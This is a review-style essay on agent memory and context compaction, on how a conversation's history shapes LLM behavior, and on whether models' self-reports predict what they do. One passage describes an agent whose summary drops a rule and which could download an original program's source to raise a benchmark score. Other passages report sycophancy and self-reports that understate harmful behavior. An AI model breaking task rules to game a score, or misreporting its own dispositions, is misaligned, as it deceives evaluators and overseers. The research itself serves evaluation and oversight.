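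The error rates were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, no better than guessing. With the full list left in the context, the error rate on the same kind of questions was 2%. The model could do the task, so the summary had lost the information.

The summaries accurately described the list in general terms, mentioning fake PayPal pages, Wikipedia articles and Canadian hockey. But the unlisted addresses came from the same dataset and fitted the description equally well.

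Length explains only part of the failure. The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, which is less than one bit per address and a tenth of the size of the 18 kB filter. But a Bloom filter of that length would have been wrong about a third of the time, and the lowest possible error rate at that length for a method that never misses a listed item is about a quarter. The model wrote readable prose, which is a poor format for thousands of unrelated facts. Tirmazi and colleagues tested only one service on one kind of question, and they did not settle whether a model could reliably use a filter written into its context. An agent with tools could avoid the problem by saving the list to a file.

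### When a short state is enough

In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026) found that an agent with a known task often needs much less than the full history. They used two text games, ALFWorld, which involves household chores, and ScienceWorld, which involves science experiments. Instead of the history, the agent read a short state that a Python program updated after every step. For each type of task, a language model proposed and revised programs, and the search favored short states among those that kept success within 10% of the full-history agent's. The agent itself, GPT-5.6 Luna, stayed the same.

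The table shows the average number of tokens the agent read per step and its success on new instances of each task, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Tokens, full history | Tokens, learned state | Success, full history | Success, learned state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | 281 | 82 | 99% | 96% |
| Look in Light | 296 | 247 | 98% | 100% |
| Clean & Place | 519 | 245 | 70% | 73% |
| Heat & Place | 555 | 172 | 78% | 85% |
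| Cool & Place | 561 | 167 | 75% | 73% |
| Two Objects | 430 | 402 | 92% | 89% |
| Lifespan | 260 | 136 | 86% | 92% |
| Forces | 394 | 412 | 64% | 69% |
| Classification | 395 | 169 | 44% | 46% |
| Genetics | 401 | 247 | 69% | 86% |

Across all 254 instances, success was 81.9% with the learned states and 80.2% with the full history, a difference well within the noise. The learned states were shorter than the history by between 7% (Two Objects) and 71% (Pick & Place), except in Forces, where the learned state was 5% longer. For Two Objects and Forces, the search found nothing better than a list of the last 40 steps. Shorter states may still exist, because the search doesn't prove that its result is the smallest possible. In BabyAI, a grid world with much longer episodes, the learned state was up to 95% shorter than the history.

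The Pick & Place state records where the agent is, what it is holding, where it has looked, and which stage of the task it has reached. Even a small entry can be essential. In Clean & Place, Chittepu and colleagues hid the record of which objects were already clean. The agent's success rate fell from 73% to 4% because it kept washing the same object until it ran out of steps.

These results are consistent with the failure on web addresses, because the number of classes depends on what can come next. The next question could be about any of the 15,000 addresses, and knowing about one is almost no help with another. An agent that has to put a mug on a desk must answer the same question at every step, which is what to do next to get the mug there, and most of what it has seen can't change the answer.

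According to *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026), several histories can safely share one memory for a given question if and only if a single action is good enough after all of them. This can allow far more merging than causal states do, since the histories may differ in every other way. It isn't enough for each pair of histories to have such an action. For example, if actions 1 and 2 work after one history, 2 and 3 after another, and 1 and 3 after a third, then every pair has an action in common but no action works after all three.

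Even when a short state would be enough, a model may fail to write it. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (Shen and Li, 2026) used text-based cooking games in which an agent sees only its current surroundings and a written state. Given a state of about 47 tokens computed from the true facts of the game, the agent won at least 98% of games. With states of up to 128 tokens written by a language model, it won at most 17%. The model had to choose which facts to keep before it was clear which ones would matter, and a fact survived only if every later rewrite kept it. The model had only four billion parameters, so a stronger one might do better. But *CompAct-Bench* (2026) tested leading models on search, coding and office tasks with summaries a tenth as long as the history, and their scores afterwards ranged from 46.0% to 68.5%.

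### Performance and behavior

Chittepu and colleagues call a state sufficient if the agent succeeds about as often with it as with the full history. This is a weaker condition than screening off the past. They prove that the difference in success rates is never larger than the total difference in behavior, which they measure by adding up the differences in the agent's action probabilities at each step, so an agent that behaves the same with both succeeds equally often. They chose the weaker condition because many tasks can be done in several ways, and an agent may therefore behave differently with the state than with the history and still succeed as often.

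A benchmark that scores only the finished release notes would give the same mark to a coding assistant that asks before deleting files and one that doesn't. A state that preserves behavior must also record whatever makes one of them ask. The shortest such state is therefore at least as long as the shortest one that preserves success on the benchmark, and may be much longer.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a summary can preserve an agent's benchmark scores and still omit rules the agent must follow. On three long benchmarks, starting compaction earlier made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The goal in these benchmarks never changes, and the agent can reread its work in files, so the summary doesn't have to include that work. But the summary does have to include any rules that exist only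 in the conversation. In one benchmark, agents must recreate a program without copying it, going online or building on the original, and on average the first summary left out about one of those three rules. An agent whose summary omits the rule against going online could download the original source code and score higher.

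## Does the past matter once the current task state is known?

A customer asks a booking assistant for a hotel in the north of town, then changes the request to the center. The current task state is "hotel, center". If that state is sufficient, the assistant will behave exactly as it would have if the customer had first asked for the south or had asked for the center from the start. Researchers can test this by holding a candidate state fixed, changing what came before it, and checking whether the assistant's behavior changes.

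Studies from 2025 and 2026 defined the current state in quite different ways, from the user's current wishes to the outcome of the last turn, and the past still mattered in all of them. How much it mattered is less clear, because several of the effects shrink after accounting for noise or for how the researchers chose their conversations.

### One message or several

Much of this work builds on *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), by Laban and colleagues. They split single-message tasks into pieces called shards and had a simulated user reveal the shards over several turns. In a sharded math problem, the user might ask the question first and then supply the numbers one at a time. By the last turn, the model has all the information in the original message, so the candidate state is the complete list of requirements.

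That list doesn't determine how well the model will do. Aptitude, roughly a model's performance in its better runs, was 16% lower on average with sharded tasks. Reliability suffered more, with the best and worst runs of the same sharded task differing by 50 percentage points on average. Laban and colleagues found that models proposed full answers before they had the necessary information, then relied too heavily on those wrong answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last turns, and wrote long replies that probably introduced extra assumptions.

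Models also perform worse when the user withdraws earlier requirements. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned tasks into dialogues where the user's wishes change, but kept the final task and its grading the same. Across eight models, fully correct solutions were significantly rarer than when the user stated the final task in one message. In a set of 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues included more withdrawn and replaced information. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found the same problem in newer models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20.

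These comparisons change several things at once. A seven-turn conversation is longer than a single message, is worded differently, and contains the model's own replies. The results show that a model given only the final requirements behaves differently from one given the whole conversation, so the replacement reading fails. They don't show which part of the past causes the difference.

### A value the user has withdrawn

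Dokme and Heck looked at one part of the past, the words in which a customer stated a wish that no longer applies. They used eight open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and two collections of task dialogues. In MultiWOZ, customers look for hotels, restaurants and the like, and the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset covers 45 services. Their candidate for the current state is the datasets' record of what the customer currently wants. The models never see this record, so they tested whether it would be enough for an observer predicting the models' behavior.

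After a customer changes a value, the old one can still be read from the model's internal activity. Dokme and Heck trained simple classifiers on this activity at the place where the customer had stated the old value. The classifiers picked the old value over the new one 87% to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is unsurprising, since later text can't change what these models computed at an earlier position. The result doesn't show that the models use the old value.

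To find out, the researchers built 214 pairs of dialogues for each model. Both dialogues in a pair mention the same two values in the same places. Only the closing cue differs, so that the first value still applies in one dialogue and the second has replaced it in the other. In a hotel search, for example, both dialogues might mention the north and then the center, with a last line that either keeps the north or switches to the center. The researchers then masked the first value, which means that they stopped the model from drawing on those words when it processed later text. They measured the effect on

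log P(first value) − log P(second value)

Masking the old words lowered the natural log odds of the first value against the second by 14.66 on average when the first value still applied, and by 6.31 when the second had replaced it. The smaller drop still divides the odds by about 550. Masking a random stretch of the same length had almost no effect. Changing the request therefore weakened the influence of the old words but didn't remove it, so the past still matters once the correct current task state is known.

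Dokme and Heck warn against drawing strong conclusions from the 6.31 alone, because hiding the only mention of a value will make that value less likely anyway. Stronger evidence is that the same words had more influence while they still applied. Even a large change in odds may make no practical difference. If the model would have searched for the old value once in a million conversations, users wouldn't notice if those odds were divided by 550.

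The models' ordinary errors show how often the old words change a decision. Dokme and Heck ran two of the smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, through 6,000 simulated customer goals each and collected the searches each model made after the customer had mentioned both an old and a new value. Qwen used only the old value in 29 of 753 searches, and Llama did so in 121 of 884. When the old mention was masked, Qwen switched to the new value in 17 of its 29 errors, and Llama did in 47 of its 121. Masking random text instead fixed only 3 of Qwen's errors and 8 of Llama's. Masking the old mention made 2 of Qwen's 692 correct searches wrong, and 9 of Llama's 702.

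After subtracting the cases that random masking also fixed, the old mention caused an error in about 2% of the Qwen model's searches and 4% of the Llama model's. Even these few errors mean that the current state is not a sufficient statistic, because the type of error depends on what the customer wanted before. An assistant that errs after a change from north to center searches the north, and after a change from south to center it searches the south, so an observer who knows only that the customer now wants the center can't tell which mistake to expect.

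Even four turns after the change, masking the original mention of the old value still shifted the log-odds by 4.7 to 11.6, depending on the model. In four of the eight models, that mention had a stronger effect at that point than the new value's original mention. Later repetitions of either value were still visible to the models, so this doesn't mean that they had gone back to the old one.

Larger models are much better at following a change. On a separate set of 480 paired dialogues, Qwen2.5-7B chose the valid value in both dialogues of a pair 3% of the time, while Llama-3.1-70B did so 72% of the time. Dokme and Heck did not test the leading commercial models, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

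### The assistant's own earlier replies

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's messages fixed and changes the assistant's earlier replies. The candidate state is the full sequence of user messages. If that state is sufficient, changing the replies should not affect the assistant's final answer.

The researchers started from completed sharded conversations, built from 627 tasks in six families, including code, math and database queries. The five models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. In each conversation, they replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. This is a simple form of forked replay, in which a tester copies a conversation, changes one thing and runs it forward.

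Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. This small average increase combines large changes in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call software functions and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149, while the other four models improved on average.

In 1,924 of the conversations, the final answer was either right or wrong. Replacing the assistant's replies with "Acknowledged" changed the outcome in 26% of these, turning 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of the new failures are easy to understand, because a user may refer to code that the assistant wrote three turns ago, and the replacement removes that code.

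Replacing long replies with one word also makes the context much shorter. To check whether length alone explained the effect, Li and colleagues repeated the neutral word until each replacement had as many words as the original. On 264 conversations set aside for this comparison, the short replacement improved scores by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068. The content of the replies therefore seems to matter more than their length, although texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens.

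To find the replies responsible, the researchers then replaced one assistant reply at a time and let the model rewrite its later replies, keeping the user's messages unchanged. They applied this procedure, which they call Turn Surgery, to 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 63.7% of these, at least one replacement improved the final score. In 48.4% of the 157 conversations with right-or-wrong answers, at least one replacement turned failure into success.

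These percentages overstate how often a single reply causes a conversation to go badly. Li and colleagues picked conversations that had gone badly, so even an unedited second attempt would tend to go better. They also counted a conversation if replacing any one of its roughly six replies improved it. If a plain rerun succeeded only 10% of the time, six independent reruns would include at least one success in 47% of conversations. Reruns vary even at temperature 0. When the researchers repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

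For a better comparison, the researchers also reran the later turns of 40 Qwen3-14B conversations without changing any reply. Replacing a reply improved the score by 0.085 more than the unedited rerun did (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of 219 replacements, 57 did better than the unedited rerun, 127 did the same and 35 did worse. So the assistant's own words affect what it does later, at least in this model, but most replacements made no difference to the score.

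*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) made a similar comparison with 48 sharded math problems and smaller models. One version of each conversation kept the model's replies, and the other contained only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 problems with its replies in the context and 43 without them. Mistral-7B solved 3 with its replies and 17 without them. Llama-4 Scout solved 41 with its replies and 46 without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

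Mistral-7B's failures are a clear case of hidden path dependence. Until the user supplied the last piece of information, the correct reply was usually to ask for more. With several such requests in the context, the model tended to ask again at the last turn, when it already had everything it needed. Given the same facts without those earlier requests in the context, it answered.

Sharded tasks may make this dependence look more common than it is in everyday use. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real conversations, models could often respond about as well with their earlier replies removed. Many later questions didn't depend on what the assistant had said. But two equally good replies can commit the assistant to different plans.

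### Conversational inertia

Earlier replies may influence later ones through imitation, because language models tend to continue patterns in their context and a long conversation contains many examples of the assistant's replies. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) calls this tendency to repeat earlier behavior "conversational inertia". It reports an analysis of attention weights, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Each token in a new reply drew heavily on tokens at about the same position in earlier replies.

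The candidate state here is the agent's current situation in its environment, such as its position in a maze. From the same situation, the model chose one action with the full history and another with only the last few rounds. The two actions often differed, and those chosen with the full history were more repetitive.

A difference in actions isn't enough to establish inertia, because shortening the history also removes information the agent may need, such as which corridors are dead ends. If that loss explained the difference, the shorter context should have led to worse results, but overall it led to better ones. Wan and colleagues cut the context back to the latest round whenever it reached twelve rounds. Qwen3-8B's average score over eight environments was 68.9 with this method and 54.4 with the full history. In the maze, its score rose from 39 to 83. GPT-4o-mini's average rose from 64.6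 to 71.1, although it did better with the full history in two of the eight environments.

Qwen3-8B scored 68.8 when it was given a written summary each time its context was cleared, no better than with clearing alone. Much of the benefit of summarizing may therefore come from removing the earlier context. A developer who sees an agent improve after compaction can't conclude that the summary captured the state of the task.

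Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, found a similar pattern when users add information or correct mistakes. In their example, a user changes the budget for a trip, but the model keeps its ride-hailing plan and suggests finding a carpool, although the user is in a hurry. They selected failed conversations whose tasks the model could usually solve when given all the information in a single message. With GPT-4o as the judge, they traced 70% to 90% of the errors to the model's earlier replies.

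The final reply also tended to resemble the one before it about as closely whether the conversation ended well or badly. If models carry over both good and bad work, that would help explain why removing earlier replies improved some of Li and colleagues' conversations and worsened others. But Chen and colleagues' evidence for the cause is weaker, because it rests on another model's judgment rather than on changing the replies.

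### Is the last turn enough?

A much smaller candidate state is a single fact about the last turn, such as whether the assistant refused. *Old Habits Die Hard* tests such candidates for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy (going along with the user at the expense of the truth). Three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B, each held 100 conversations of 20 turns on each of six datasets. A program searched every response for telltale words or the correct answer and recorded whether the behavior was present.

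The researchers modeled each record as a Markov chain with two states, present and absent. In a first-order chain, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. They estimated these probabilities by counting how often each state followed itself or the other. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, a refusal was followed by another refusal 89% of the time, and an answer by another answer 70% of the time.

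The trace is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, here 0.89 for refusing and 0.70 for answering, which gives 1.59. A trace of 1 means that the last turn makes no difference, and subtracting 1 from the trace gives the size of the effect. Refusals followed 89% of refusals and 30% of answers, so a previous refusal raised the chance of another by 0.89 − 0.30 = 0.59. The average trace over all six datasets was 1.31.

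The researchers then tested whether older turns matter when the last one is known. For the turn two back, they compared the chance of a refusal after two refusals in a row with the chance after an answer followed by a refusal. If the last turn were sufficient, the two would be equal. The chance was higher after two refusals, so the last turn wasn't sufficient. A similar comparison found a small effect of the turn three back, but the last turn had by far the strongest influence.

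Both results have a serious confound, because the researchers placed similar questions next to each other to make the conversations coherent. A model that refuses questions about weapons and answers questions about health will produce runs of refusals and runs of answers, even if it ignores earlier turns. Older turns will also seem to matter, because three refusals in a row are better evidence of a dangerous topic than one.

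Labeling errors can also make older turns seem to matter, as in the earlier example of a program that mislabeled one reply in ten. Here, a manual check of 900 answers found an error rate of 6.5%. If only the last turn had any influence, with the refusal probabilities above, random errors at that rate would still make the turn two back appear to change the chance of a recorded refusal by about four percentage points.

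In a stricter check with Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers kept the current question the same and compared the model's answers after turns with and without the behavior. The table lists the resulting sums beside the traces for similar and shuffled questions, which are averaged over all three models.

| Dataset and behavior | Similar questions together | Questions shuffled | Same question, Llama only |
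|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, hallucination | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| TriviaQA, hallucination | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| SORRY-Bench, refusal | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Do-Not-Answer, refusal | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user right but unsure | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user wrong but confident | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |

All six sums in the last column are above 1, so some dependence on the past remains. But on Do-Not-Answer the effect falls from 0.59 to 0.05, which suggests that most of the apparent persistence came from the order of the questions. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the last one covers a single model and a smaller pool of questions. The paper interprets the low traces for shuffled questions as a sign that changes of topic weaken the influence of the past, but removing the confound from question order would lower them too.

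The same paper also reports a simpler count that doesn't use the chain. Some questions came up in more than one of Llama's coherent conversations. For 9% to 33% of these questions, depending on the dataset, the model showed the behavior in one conversation but not in another. The model always picked its most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the difference. At least for those questions, the current question alone didn't determine how the model behaved.

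He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, offer apparent evidence that the past does not matter once the current state is known. They asked models a question and then repeated a prompt such as "Think again" for nine more turns. A first-order chain with the states "correct" and "incorrect" predicted average accuracy well. With "Think again" on math questions, its prediction after ten turns was off by 0.38 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

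A first-order Markov chain can match a model's average accuracy without predicting individual conversations well. Suppose a model never changes its answer to half of the questions and switches between right and wrong every turn on the other half. If it starts out right on half of each group, its average accuracy is always 50%. A first-order chain that switches half the time predicts that average exactly. But someone who knows only whether the last answer was right has a 50% chance of predicting whether the next one will be, and knowing the last two answers makes the prediction certain. If both were right or both were wrong, the next will be the same, and if they differed, the model will switch again.

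### A correct record of the task

The most complete candidate is an exact record of the task's current state. Şenol tested this with 100-turn dialogues about topics such as budgets and warehouse stock. Each turn reported new events and asked a question. For example, turn 7 might report that warehouse B had received 40 crates of a part, and turn 8 might ask how many it now held. A conventional program tracked the true state and computed the correct answer to each question.

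GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 dialogues twice, once with the full conversation in context and once with only the user's new message and the program's record of the state before the current turn. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 21–100 | Correct record, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
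| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Harder questions don't explain the collapse. In dialogues where the questions stayed easy throughout, accuracy after turn 20 was between 0.10 and 0.14 with the full history and between 0.82 and 0.86 with the record. Şenol points out that the record simultaneously shortens the context, removes the model's earlier replies and supplies a state that is certain to be correct. The experiment shows that a correct record helps, but not which of these changes is responsible. A model that had to write its own summary would probably be less accurate.

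The record contains everything in the past that affects the correct answer, so it is sufficient for predicting what the assistant should say. On the replacement reading, however, it is not sufficient for predicting what the assistant will say. The assistant is wrong about nine times out of ten when given the full history, and replacing that history with the record makes it much more accurate.

The record could still be sufficient for predicting the model's behavior. If the model answered correctly 10% of the time after any long conversation and otherwise picked a number at random, reading the transcript would not improve the predictions of an observer who already had the record.

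The errors in Şenol's data seem less random than that. When GPT-4o-mini answered the same question several times from the same full history, its answers late in the dialogue agreed with each other at a rate of about 0.64, although only 8% of them were correct. Something in the context was steering it toward particular wrong answers. A mistake from an earlier turn is a plausible source, and the correct record would leave it out. Confirming this would require comparing answers to the same question after different conversations that lead to the same record, which Şenol did not do.

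## Do a model's reports about itself predict what it does next?

An observer who wants to know whether an assistant is confident, cautious or about to give in to a user often has only what the assistant writes about itself, such as "I'm not sure about this, so I'll check before acting." A conventional program could keep Şenol's record of the task, but it couldn't record these states.

For a report like this to be sufficient because it describes the assistant, three things must be true. First, the report must reflect something inside the model. It may not, since a model can claim to have made a secret choice that it never made. Second, whatever the report reflects must cause the behavior. Third, once the report is known, the history must add nothing that helps predict the behavior.

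A high correlation between a model's reports and its behavior can suggest that the reports track something that drives the behavior, but it can't show that knowing the history wouldn't improve the prediction. Suppose an assistant's caution is the sum of two independent parts, one that depends on its confidence and one that depends on whether the user scolded it earlier. If its report gives the first part exactly, and that part accounts for 81% of the variance in caution, the correlation between report and caution is √0.81, or 0.9. But an observer who also knew about the scolding could predict the assistant's caution perfectly.

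A low correlation doesn't rule out sufficiency either, because the rest of the variation may come from random sampling. When the relationships are linear, a sufficient report must satisfy

r(history, behavior) = r(history, report) × r(report, behavior)

In the example, the correlation between the scolding and caution is √0.19, or about 0.44. The right-hand side is zero because the report is unrelated to the scolding. Studies of self-reports usually measure only the correlation between report and behavior.

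### Separating the report from the behavior

A report can also predict behavior by influencing it, even if it doesn't describe the model's current state. Once "I'll check before acting" is in the context, it is part of the input for every later reply, and the model may follow it like an instruction. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* by comparing how well reports predicted behavior within the same conversation and across separate ones.

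Eleven models answered a questionnaire and did a task, without being told that the two should agree. In the sycophancy task, the model answers a moral dilemma, sees a conflicting opinion and answers again. The score is how often it changes its answer. In the honesty task, it answers a factual question, rates its confidence, and rates it again on review. The other tasks are a card game that measures risk-taking and a text version of the implicit association test, which looks for stereotyped associations.

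One questionnaire followed the Theory of Planned Behavior and asked about a particular action in a particular situation, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a game. The other measured the Big Five, which are broad personality traits such as agreeableness. The researchers varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and used two versions of the first questionnaire that described opposite policies, such as judging independently and deferring when unsure. This gave about 54 pairs of report and behavior for each model and task.

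In the same conversation, the Big Five predicted almost nothing, with a best average correlation of 0.07 on the honesty, sycophancy and risk tasks. The specific questions averaged 0.40 on those tasks, close to the 0.47 that psychologists find between people's intentions and their behavior. The table gives the average correlations for the specific questions, and its last two columns show how well a model's reports and its behavior each matched between the two setups.

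| Task | Report with behavior, same conversation | Report with behavior, separate conversations | Reports across setups | Behavior across setups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit association | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Separating the two removed the link for sycophancy but left it mostly intact for honesty and fully intact for implicit association. With all tasks pooled, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across conversations, while Qwen3-235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

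A momentary state can't explain the links that survived, because it would have ended with the first conversation. A stable trait in the model's weights could explain them, as could the settings the two conversations shared, including the system prompt. For sycophancy, the best explanation is that the questionnaire and the task shared a context. The models described themselves fairly similarly in both setups but behaved differently in the task, so having the questionnaire in the context must have changed what they did. Kocielnik and colleagues observe that a model asked to evaluate a policy tends to adopt it.

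The surviving link for implicit association is negative, so stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. This may be a result of the scoring, because the researchers scored behavior by how well it matched the policy in that version of the questionnaire. Suppose a model always makes the same stereotyped associations but endorses unbiased categorization more strongly than fast, intuitive categorization. Its behavior counts as a mismatch with the policy it prefers and a match with the other, which gives a negative correlation even though the behavior never varied. The consistency of 0.98 in the table fits this explanation.

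A link between report and behavior that works through the context is as useful as any other to a supervisor reading a live conversation, because the report is still there when the assistant acts. But the link doesn't carry over to other conversations, so a developer can't use a questionnaire before release to learn how readily the deployed assistant will give in to users. Even within one conversation, the correlations don't show that the report is sufficient, because the model answered the questionnaire at the start, when there was almost no earlier history that could have improved the prediction.

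### Asking changes the state

Asking a model to report its state can change that state. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) had small open models hold 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user on everyday topics such as meal planning. After each turn, Martorell asked the model to rate its wellbeing, interest, focus or impulsivity from 0 to 9. Each question went into its own copy of the conversation, so the model never saw its earlier ratings. The models' most likely answers were nearly always the same few numbers, so Martorell averaged the ten digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it.

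Martorell trained linear probes to measure the states independently. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) into a score for a concept such as happy versus sad. In Llama-3.2-3B, the ratings had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.76 with the probe scores for the reply just before the question.

The paper's revised version, *Don't Ask*, covers eight models with up to 27 billion parameters and is much less favorable. Asking for a rating shifted the probe scores by about 3.1 standard deviations, and the ratings mostly tracked the shifted scores. Martorell concludes that such ratings shouldn't be used to measure the model's state before the question. Even the match after the question may be partly an artifact, because by then the activations also represent the number the model is about to give.

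A neutral question shifted the scores about as much, so the effect isn't specific to questions about feelings. If any new message can move a state this far, even a perfect report of that state might be of little use for predicting behavior several turns later.

The ratings depend on something internal. When Martorell steered the models by adding a concept's direction to their activations as they ran, the ratings moved as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. But a rating often matched another concept's probe better than the probe for the concept being rated. The models' ratings of themselves also correlated with their ratings of the user (0.27 to 0.38) only slightly less than with their ratings of "the assistant" in the third person (0.31 to 0.44). Larger models gave more distinct ratings of themselves and the user, but their ratings were no more specific to the concept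 being rated.

When an assistant answers a question about its state, the question and answer become part of the model's input for every later reply in that conversation. The sycophancy result shows that this can change what the model does. A tester can keep the exchange out of the original conversation by asking in a copy and then discarding it, as Martorell did, but the answer then comes from a conversation that includes the question, which the original does not.

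A statement could become more nearly sufficient if the model acts on it. Suppose the two coding assistants from the beginning, one inclined to ask before deleting and the other not, both answer a question about their plans with "I always check before deleting." If the second assistant then does what it said, the two will behave more alike despite their different histories. Its statement would predict its later behavior better than it described its earlier inclination. But a supervisor couldn't use the statement to learn what the second assistant would have done if nobody had asked.

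### Describing AI assistants in general

Studies that compare many models test whether self-reports capture stable differences between them. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested whether self-reports had failed in earlier studies because the questionnaires were designed for people. Its new questionnaire had 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers fell into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

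Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to everyday requests. Three language models rated all of them, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was only 0.09. For guardedness it was −0.14, although people and the model judges largely agreed about which models were guarded (0.63). The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with only 25 models the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words the models wrote.

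For responsiveness, the self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at 0.18 with the human ratings. Only one test supports this difference, with a p-value of 0.04, so it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, language models may share an idea of what a good assistant is like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate each other. A developer who checked self-reports only against a model judge would then overestimate how well the reports predict behavior.

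In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in the advice models give. They turned questionnaire statements into dilemmas, such as whether to book a trip in a five-minute sale before checking one's savings. They compared how much 25 models agreed with the statements to what the models advised in the matching dilemmas, using only dilemmas on which people were divided. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

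A low self-rating doesn't strictly contradict a rate above 50%, because the two scales have no common unit. Stronger evidence against the self-ratings is that they often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others. But giving advice differs from acting, and a model might recommend a gamble that it wouldn't take with the user's files.

A model's self-reports may describe AI assistants in general rather than that particular model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine evaluations and 12 model configurations. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each academic subject. The researchers then asked the same questions about capable AI agents in general. The table shows how well different predictions matched a model's behavior across situations.

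| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' reports about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

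A model's report about itself predicted its behavior no better than its answer about AI agents in general, and less well than other models' reports about themselves. When both were given a record of the model's past behavior, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with its behavior, while those of a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28. Asking about "you" consistently lowered the models' estimates of their own harmful behavior. Blandfort and Pawar found no clear improvement in self-reports from larger models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

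### Evidence of self-knowledge

Other experiments suggest that models have some privileged access to their own dispositions, meaning they can use information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behavior in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were more accurate than those of a second model trained on records of the first model's behavior. The survey calls the evidence for privileged access mixed because, for example, models' judgments about grammar don't match their own sentence probabilities any better than they match other models'.

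*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found that a model gave accurate self-reports without being trained to give them. The researchers taught Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had hidden, random weights on attributes such as price and noise, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense. The researchers trained the model only on the choices and asked it in separate conversations to state the weights. The correlation between the stated weights and those implied by its choices rose from 0.25 early in training to 0.83 later, although the choices improved only slightly over that period.

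Atkinson and colleagues also measured which parts of the trained weights mattered for choosing and which for reporting. In 32 pairs of models that chose about equally well, the similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the others. This is good evidence that an accurate report can draw on the same thing that drives behavior. But the preferences were in the weights, which are the same in every conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can report how a particular conversation history has affected it. Scale also mattered, since versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters in the same model family learned the choices but ended up giving reports that were negatively correlated with them.

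To study momentary states, researchers usually create them by changing a model's activations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. When they made the change a few layers later, its accuracy fell to 37.7%.

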